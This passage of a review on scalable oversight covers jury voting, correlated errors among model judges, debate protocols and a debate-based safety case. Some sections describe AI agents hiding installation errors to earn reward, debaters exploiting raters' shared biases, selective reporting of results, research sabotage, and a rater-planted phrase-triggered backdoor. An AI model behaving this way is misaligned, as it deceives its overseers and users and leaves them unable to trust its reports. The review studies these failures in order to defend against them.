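Each term is the chance that exactly $k$ raters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority.

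| Accuracy of each rater (%) | Majority of 3 (%) | Majority of 7 (%) | Majority of 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 78 | 87 | 98 |
| 60 | 65 | 71 | 85 |
| 40 | 35 | 29 | 15 |

A panel is more accurate than its individual raters if they are usually right, and less accurate if they are usually wrong. *Accord* (2026), which proposes juries for settling disputes on a blockchain, uses the same formula and warns that shared sources and common misinformation can make jurors' errors correlated, a case the formula doesn't cover.

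Carro and colleagues provide some evidence from human judges who read debates about unfamiliar technologies. In one condition, groups of two to four judges discussed their answers after the debate for 3 to 10 minutes with a neutral coordinator. In a second condition, each judge instead discussed their answer with two models that argued for different answers.

The researchers grouped judgments that people had made individually and calculated what a vote would have decided. In confidence-weighted voting, a more confident person's vote counts for more, so one person with a confidence of 90 out of 100 can outvote two people with a confidence of 40 each.

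| Method | Correct before debate (%) | Correct after debate (%) | Correct after discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

The voting rows count group decisions, while the discussion rows count individual answers. Only the two gains from voting were statistically significant. Discussion among people added nothing to what the debate had achieved, and the small gain from discussion with models could be due to chance.

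The gains of nearly 20 percentage points exaggerate the benefit of voting, because voting lowered the starting figure. Across the conditions that supplied the votes, slightly fewer than half of the individual answers were right before the debate, and Condorcet's formula predicts that voting makes accuracy worse in that case. After the debate, 61.3 percent of individual answers were right. A majority vote raised this by only about one point, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it by four. The percentages are consistent with a total of 72 groups, in which case weighting increased the number of correct groups from 45 to 47.

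Each participant also judged only one debate, so the experiment can't show how much of the disagreement came from people who would have answered differently on another day.

### Juries whose members make the same mistakes

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, proposes debate-by-jury, in which several human judges decide each debate. He worries that debaters can steer an argument toward a judge's blind spots. If jurors have different blind spots, the others can outvote the one who is misled. But if they share a bias, he warns, combining their votes can amplify the error.

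A jury could make a shared bias more useful to a dishonest debater. Suppose judges are right 70 percent of the time on most arguments but 40 percent of the time on arguments that appeal to a common bias. Against one judge, the dishonest debater raises its chance of winning from 30 to 60 percent by appealing to the bias. Against a majority vote of seven judges who otherwise err independently, its chance rises from 13 to 71 percent. Training with a jury would then reward the debater much more strongly for finding the bias.

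Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. To find how many independent votes the panel was worth, he used

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

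where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. However many similar judges he added, the total would never exceed about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent in a simulation where the judges had the same error rates but voted independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1 percent of items, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent. Using models from different companies did little to help, and each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

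The best single judge scored 71.8 percent, almost as much as the whole panel. But a developer without the right answers wouldn't know which judge was best, and the panel did better than a judge picked at random, which would score 67.5 percent on average. *SLMJury* (2026) also found that a panel barely improved on the best single judge when small models judged whether answers were correct. The best jury of three scored 89.61 percent, and the best single model scored 89.55.

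Carro and colleagues' experiment with model judges shows what can happen when panel members also discuss their answers. The researchers formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing two copies to hold one belief about the topic and the third to hold the opposite one. The majority's belief was false in half of the panels, so voting could do little to help. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for judges in the majority.

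Discussion did raise accuracy in panels of seven judges that mixed different models, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. But Carro and colleagues also gave those judges different personas, so the improvement may not have come from mixing models.

People may make more varied mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as his nine models. But he drew the labels at random from a pool of 100 for each item, which ignores any tendency for particular people to make the same mistakes. He also defined the right answer as the one most annotators chose, so a mistake shared by most of them would have counted as correct.

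## Which rater weaknesses does no current proposal solve?

Juries and repeated sampling correct mistakes that differ from one rater to the next, but not mistakes that nearly every rater makes. Training a model to win debates rewards it for finding these shared mistakes.

A "statistically significant" result in a drug trial usually means that if the drug did nothing, a result this strong would turn up less than 5 percent of the time. Suppose most raters think it means the result has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If Alice can steer a debate about the trial toward a question that depends on this misunderstanding, she will probably win whoever the raters are.

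### Letting a debater overrule the raters

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a change to debate for this situation. He assumes that raters are wrong about few questions, but that nobody knows which ones:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}(\text{raters answer } x \text{ wrongly}) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ describes how often each question $x$ comes up, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of questions that raters get wrong.

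A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't protect an ordinary debate. If raters get 0.1 percent of everyday questions wrong, they get 1,000 wrong out of a million. Debaters who learn to end every debate on one of those 1,000 questions can make the raters wrong every time.

Irving's remedy lets Bob replace the raters' answers to a limited share of questions:

1. Bob reads the main question. Developers then save a copy of him, called Cliff.
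2. Developers draw questions at random from $\mu$ and ask Cliff which ones he would reject. His share of rejections must not exceed $\varepsilon$.
3. Alice and Bob debate as usual, and both can predict what Cliff will reject.
4. When the debate reaches a question for the raters, Cliff sees it first. If he rejects it, Bob chooses the answer. Otherwise the raters' answer stands.

Bob couldn't list his rejections in advance because there are too many possible questions. Using a saved copy, as in cross-examination, avoids the need for a list. Cliff also starts from the same saved state each time, so he can't change his standards to suit the debate.

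The check in the second step needs no human answers. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 percent, developers could show Cliff 10,000 random questions. They would expect about 10 rejections if he rejects at exactly that rate, and about 30 if he rejects at three times that rate.

If the raters' mistakes fit within $\varepsilon$, an honest Bob can have Cliff reject those questions and supply the right answers. Alice then gains nothing by steering the debate toward the misunderstanding about significance. But a dishonest Bob can also reject questions that raters answer correctly. Irving concludes that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive wrong answers to any $\varepsilon$-sized share of questions.

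The change therefore blocks false conclusions that depend on a few human errors, but it also rejects some true ones. Raters don't learn anything from it, and it doesn't show which answers were wrong. Irving also doesn't know how well it would work with realistic debaters. Cliff would need to plan his rejections before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Different branches of an argument can also lead to the same question, so developers can't simply give each branch its own quota.

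### Which questions should count?

The guarantee also depends on which questions $\mu$ describes. It could be the distribution of questions people normally receive, which developers may not know. It could instead be the distribution of questions that trained debaters bring to raters. Developers can observe those questions, but they can't be sure that raters answer nearly all of them correctly, because the debaters may have steered toward questions that raters tend to get wrong.

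Two related proposals, *How to Avoid Debate* and *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), measure errors differently. Both assume that the final result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers used to compute it changed, which is similar to prover-estimator debate's requirement that arguments be stable. Li and colleagues note that the protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* fixes the computation at the start. This leaves less room to steer toward questions that raters get wrong, but someone must first design a suitable computation.

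*How to Avoid Debate* suggests making tasks more tolerant of errors by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. This would help if one wording confused people, but rephrasing a question about significance wouldn't correct a misunderstanding that nearly everyone shares.

### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety and decision theory, asked how anyone could measure $\varepsilon$. Developers need the right answers to count the raters' mistakes, and they don't have those answers for many important questions.

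Irving replied that developers could sometimes get better answers by giving a more expert team more time, then compare those answers with the raters'. Or they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making useful progress on its task, then lower it a little, though he conceded that this "isn't amazing".

Comparing raters with experts would reveal only the mistakes that the experts don't share. The other method finds the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the system is still useful, which may be smaller than the raters' real error rate. If the system stops being useful when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1 percent but raters are wrong about 2 percent of questions, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the procedure wouldn't reveal this.

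Dai also doubted that many questions have arguments robust enough to win. He compared the raters to a machine that can determine whether any computer program will eventually stop. If Alice needs the machine's answer about one program, Bob can reject every question that would help her, because the relevant questions are a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs.

The clinical trial could pose the same problem. Questions about one trial report make up far less than 0.1 percent of the questions people normally receive. Cliff has read the main question, so he could reject every question about the report and leave Alice with no way to defend a true summary. Limiting $\mu$ to questions about that report would prevent this, but developers would then need to know that raters answer nearly all of those questions correctly. Irving's reply did not address this objection.

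Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a theory of human error needs more detail. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or ill, and many of those mistakes are close to random, whereas manipulation produces mistakes in a particular direction. Irving's limit would cover manipulation only if the raters' error rate stayed below $\varepsilon$ while a debater was trying to raise it.

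### Questions people have never had to answer

In a related discussion, Dai worried about questions unlike any the rater has considered. A rater might give a confused answer, need a long time to think, or fall for an unfamiliar argument that works on people like a jailbreak on a model. He thinks people handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow. They can also accept a wrong philosophical idea and then be hard to talk out of it.

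Irving broadly agreed with the concern. He hoped a protocol could report uncertainty when a debate moved too far from questions people answer reliably. Developers might also write parts of a problem as code or formal proofs, so that fewer steps depended on human judgment. Dai replied that nobody can quickly become confident that such a formal version is right. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, proposals that looked good at first have turned out to be flawed.

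Irving used Newtonian physics as an analogy. It is reliable in everyday conditions but wrong at very high speeds, and physicists noticed where it failed before they had a replacement. Debaters might similarly persuade a rater that a familiar theory doesn't apply to a question, even if they couldn't explain a better theory. The system would then decline to answer.

That would make the system safer but less useful, because the models might have learned the better theory while people couldn't use it. Dai objected that nobody can say exactly where our philosophical theories are reliable. He also thought it would be disastrous to build AI that relied on a theory as limited as Newton's, particularly if the AI had adversaries. Irving considered this outcome less likely than Dai did but did not dismiss it. So far, the answers to shared errors about familiar questions are only theoretical, and nobody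 has worked out a protocol for unfamiliar questions.

### What a safety case assumes about raters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a case that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company won't sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data center and learns through debate.

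Simulated human judges decide the debates, so the argument has to limit both people's errors about reality and the simulation's errors in predicting what people would say. If people are wrong about 3 percent of questions and the simulation differs from them on another 2 percent, up to 5 percent of its verdicts could be wrong.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to wash out during training, so they concentrate on systematic ones. This is optimistic, because random errors that are more common in some comparisons than others can also reverse a reward model's ranking. To measure systematic errors, they propose trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check people's verdicts. They list three ways this evidence could fail:

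- People's reliability in mathematics may not carry over to questions without checkable answers.
- Researchers can test for known biases but may miss others.
- Nobody knows how low the rate of systematic error has to be.

The sketch makes the third problem easier by limiting how much harm a few errors can do. Suppose sabotaging a project would take at least 20 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions before the data center resets. An error rate of 1 percent allows about 10 bad actions on average, but 3 percent allows about 30. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error is as harmful as possible.

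The agent's error rate is the one that matters here, and it may be higher than the judges'. In the worst-case problems that Lechner and colleagues constructed, it can stay higher however long training continues, so a low error rate among the judges wouldn't by itself prove that the agent is reliable.

As an extra check, developers would put the agent's final research paper through several debates and use it only if it passed them all. Like any repeated check, this would do little about a misunderstanding that all the judges share.

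Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure. They suggest better tools for judges, better selection of judges, and rules that let debaters block questions people are likely to get wrong. Irving's rejection rule is one such rule. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the whole argument isn't strong with current techniques.

### When a good appearance earns the reward

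A rater can also give sensible judgments that reward bad behavior, because they don't see everything the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study this with a formal model. A rater sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and has to guess which course of events $s$ produced it. If the rater gives each possibility the probability $B(s \mid o)$ and its true value is $G(s)$, RLHF learns to maximize

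$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

This is how good the events look to the rater, not how good they were.

One example is an agent that installs software. It can run the installation normally, which logs any errors, or add an instruction that hides them. If the log is empty, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never tried it.

Suppose half of all installations succeed, and a success always appears in the log. A success is worth 6, doing nothing is worth 0, and a visible failure is worth −2. A hidden failure is worth −4, because the user doesn't know anything needs fixing. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an installation failed, and so values the empty log at 0.1 × (−4), or −0.4.

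| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Does nothing | 0.0 | −0.4 |

Training would teach the agent to hide errors. Asking more raters with the same suspicion would give the same result, because the problem doesn't come from random mistakes or inattention. Showing errors would be the better choice for the agent only if raters thought an empty log hid a failure more than half the time.

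Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious rater assumes the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print a long log that the rater doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the agent does worse work to look as good as it is. They call the behavior in the first example deceptive inflation. They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and RLHF prefers a policy that isn't truly optimal to one that is, the preferred policy must show at least one of these behaviors.

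Developers could try to account for the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues did this in four small simulations where they knew those beliefs exactly. The adapted training produced the best behavior in three simulations, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF produced it in none.

Even if developers know exactly what a rater believes, the learned reward could still favor hiding errors. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so developers can't infer from the rater's choices how much the rater values each kind of success separately. Casper and colleagues classed missing information as a tractable problem, but this result suggests that it is tractable mainly when developers can show raters more information.

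*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the approach by modeling what raters believe about the features that matter to them, since people rarely form beliefs about every detail of what a system did. *RLHS* (2025) instead proposes asking for feedback on outcomes the rater has already experienced, which are harder to misrepresent. For example, a user who tries to open the program will discover that it isn't there. *RLHS* simulates the outcomes to avoid long waits, but the rater then depends on the simulation being right.

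### Could an opponent reveal what the rater can't see?

Debate suits this problem well if the opponent can see what the rater can't. Bob could point to the instruction that hid the error, and the rater could check it. Some of the clearest evidence for debate came from the experiments with hidden passages, which had much the same structure.

Bob wouldn't need to catch every case. In the example above, suppose he exposes a share $b$ of hidden failures, and the rater otherwise has the same 10 percent suspicion. The average value of a hidden failure to the rater becomes

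$$-4b - 0.4(1-b)$$

which is below −2, the value of a visible failure, once $b$ exceeds about 44 percent. Above that level, training would favor showing errors. Debate might also reduce overjustification, because Alice could leave out routine details until Bob questioned them.

This works only if there is a complete record that Alice can't alter and Bob can read, and software confirms his quotations. Otherwise the rater has only Bob's word against Alice's. Bob also can't reveal facts that nobody recorded, such as what happened to patients who left the clinical trial and never returned. Holland and colleagues also point out that a correct verdict doesn't determine which true facts the judge sees.

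Li and colleagues give an example that resembles the misleading trial summary. An agent doing social science research could compute hundreds of results for different groups of people and report only the most surprising one. Every number in its paper might be accurate, but a rater who saw only the paper couldn't know about the discarded results. An opponent with the agent's full record could count them.

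Debate can therefore address hidden information when there is a trustworthy record. Without one, the solutions either don't use debate or remain theoretical. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the model about what it did, but nobody knows how to ensure that its answers match the information it has.

### When there is no right answer to recover

Protocols for finding the truth work only on questions that have a correct answer. AISI's research agenda on human error assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory determine. Buhl and colleagues exclude value judgments from the questions their agent answers.

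Suppose raters understand the clinical trial perfectly but disagree about how detailed a summary should be. Sixty percent rank a short summary first, a medium one second and a long one last. The other 40 percent rank the medium summary first, the long one second and the short one last.

The short summary beats both the medium and the long one with 60 percent of the vote. But 40 percent of raters prefer the medium summary to the short one, and all raters prefer it to the long one. On average, raters prefer the medium summary to an alternative 70 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the short one. The Borda count, which RLHF follows in the ideal case, ranks summaries by this average and so picks the medium one. A developer could also give each group its favorite. Debate could establish what each summary leaves out, but not which of these rules is right.

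Choosing a rule for combining raters' preferences is a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Halpern and colleagues survey recent work that applies this theory to RLHF, including tests of whether training methods satisfy basic standards of fairness and consistency. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that RLHF already contains a voting rule, even if developers never chose one, because its training formula turns conflicting preferences into one pattern of behavior.

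*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews alternatives, including rewards that take different groups into account and models that adapt to each user. It warns that even these methods can choose one acceptable answer and discard the others. Social choice and pluralistic methods try to represent several sets of values, but developers had not yet applied them to widely available models, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026). All these proposals aim to combine preferences rather than oversee models, and they generally assume that raters understand what they are choosing.

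Oversight could help make that assumption true. Some raters who dislike the short summary may wrongly think it omits the liver damage. A debate could correct them, and any remaining disagreement would be more likely to reflect their values. Developers would still need enough raters to distinguish mistakes from differences in values. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, each post had only three raters. When they split two to one, the researchers couldn't tell whether the dissenting rater had a different standard or had misread the post.

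Other raters have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that combining preferences and adapting a model to each user both assume that the preferences exist. If a rater has never thought about how much detail a summary needs, a debate may create the preference it was supposed to discover. The rater might choose the short or the long summary depending on which one was defended last.

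The paper recommends checking whether people give the same answer at different times and with different wording. This can identify unsettled preferences but can't determine what a model should do about them. If people have no settled preference about summary length, for example, developers could discard those judgments, but the rest of the training data would then determine how long the model's summaries are.

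### Pay, haste and motives

The theory of debate specifies what the debaters, Alice and Bob, gain by winning, but it assumes the rater does the job honestly and specifies no payoff for doing so. In practice, a rater paid 50 cents per comparison makes $6 an hour by spending five minutes on each and $30 an hour by spending one minute.

An hourly wage removes the reason to hurry but doesn't reward careful work. Developers could pay for accuracy on questions whose answers they know, but this wouldn't reward care on questions they can't answer. Extra effort may not be enough either. In *Confirmation bias*, participants who earned a bonus for correct answers still became more confident in wrong ones. Paying raters for agreeing with one another would be worse, since they could earn more by giving the popular answer even when they thought it was wrong.

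The time a rater spends on a question is also an imperfect sign of care. AISI cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly on very hard questions as well as very easy ones, because more thought helps little. In its agenda, AISI asks whether raters can learn to divide their time well between questions, and whether better judgments would make up for collecting fewer.

Careful checking becomes harder to reward as models improve, because a rater who approves everything without reading it will almost always be right. AISI notes that people find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they review is fine. Developers could insert known flaws to see which raters notice them, but this only measures attention to the kinds of flaws developers thought to insert.

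Casper and colleagues also warned in 2023 that workers were increasingly giving tasks like these to chatbots. A rater who copies a chatbot's verdict removes the human judgment that debate and the other protocols depend on. If the chatbot is similar to the model in training, it may share that model's blind spots. Having several raters judge each output wouldn't help much if they all consulted the same chatbot.

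A malicious rater could, for example, prefer dangerous answers whenever a certain phrase appears, so that the model learns to give such answers when it sees the phrase. Other raters could outvote this person if they judged the same answers, but in some projects each rater has their own conversations with the model, which nobody else judges. Casper and colleagues did not know how practical such an attack would be, though similar attacks on other kinds of training had worked with very few examples.

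Most remedies for these problems depend on how companies hire, pay and check raters, which is outside the scope of the oversight proposals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists strategic behavior by people who give feedback as a research topic, along with designing rules that give them a reason to answer honestly. Debate could make raters less tempted to hurry by giving them less to read, but a rater who wants to finish quickly can still pick the debater who sounds more confident.
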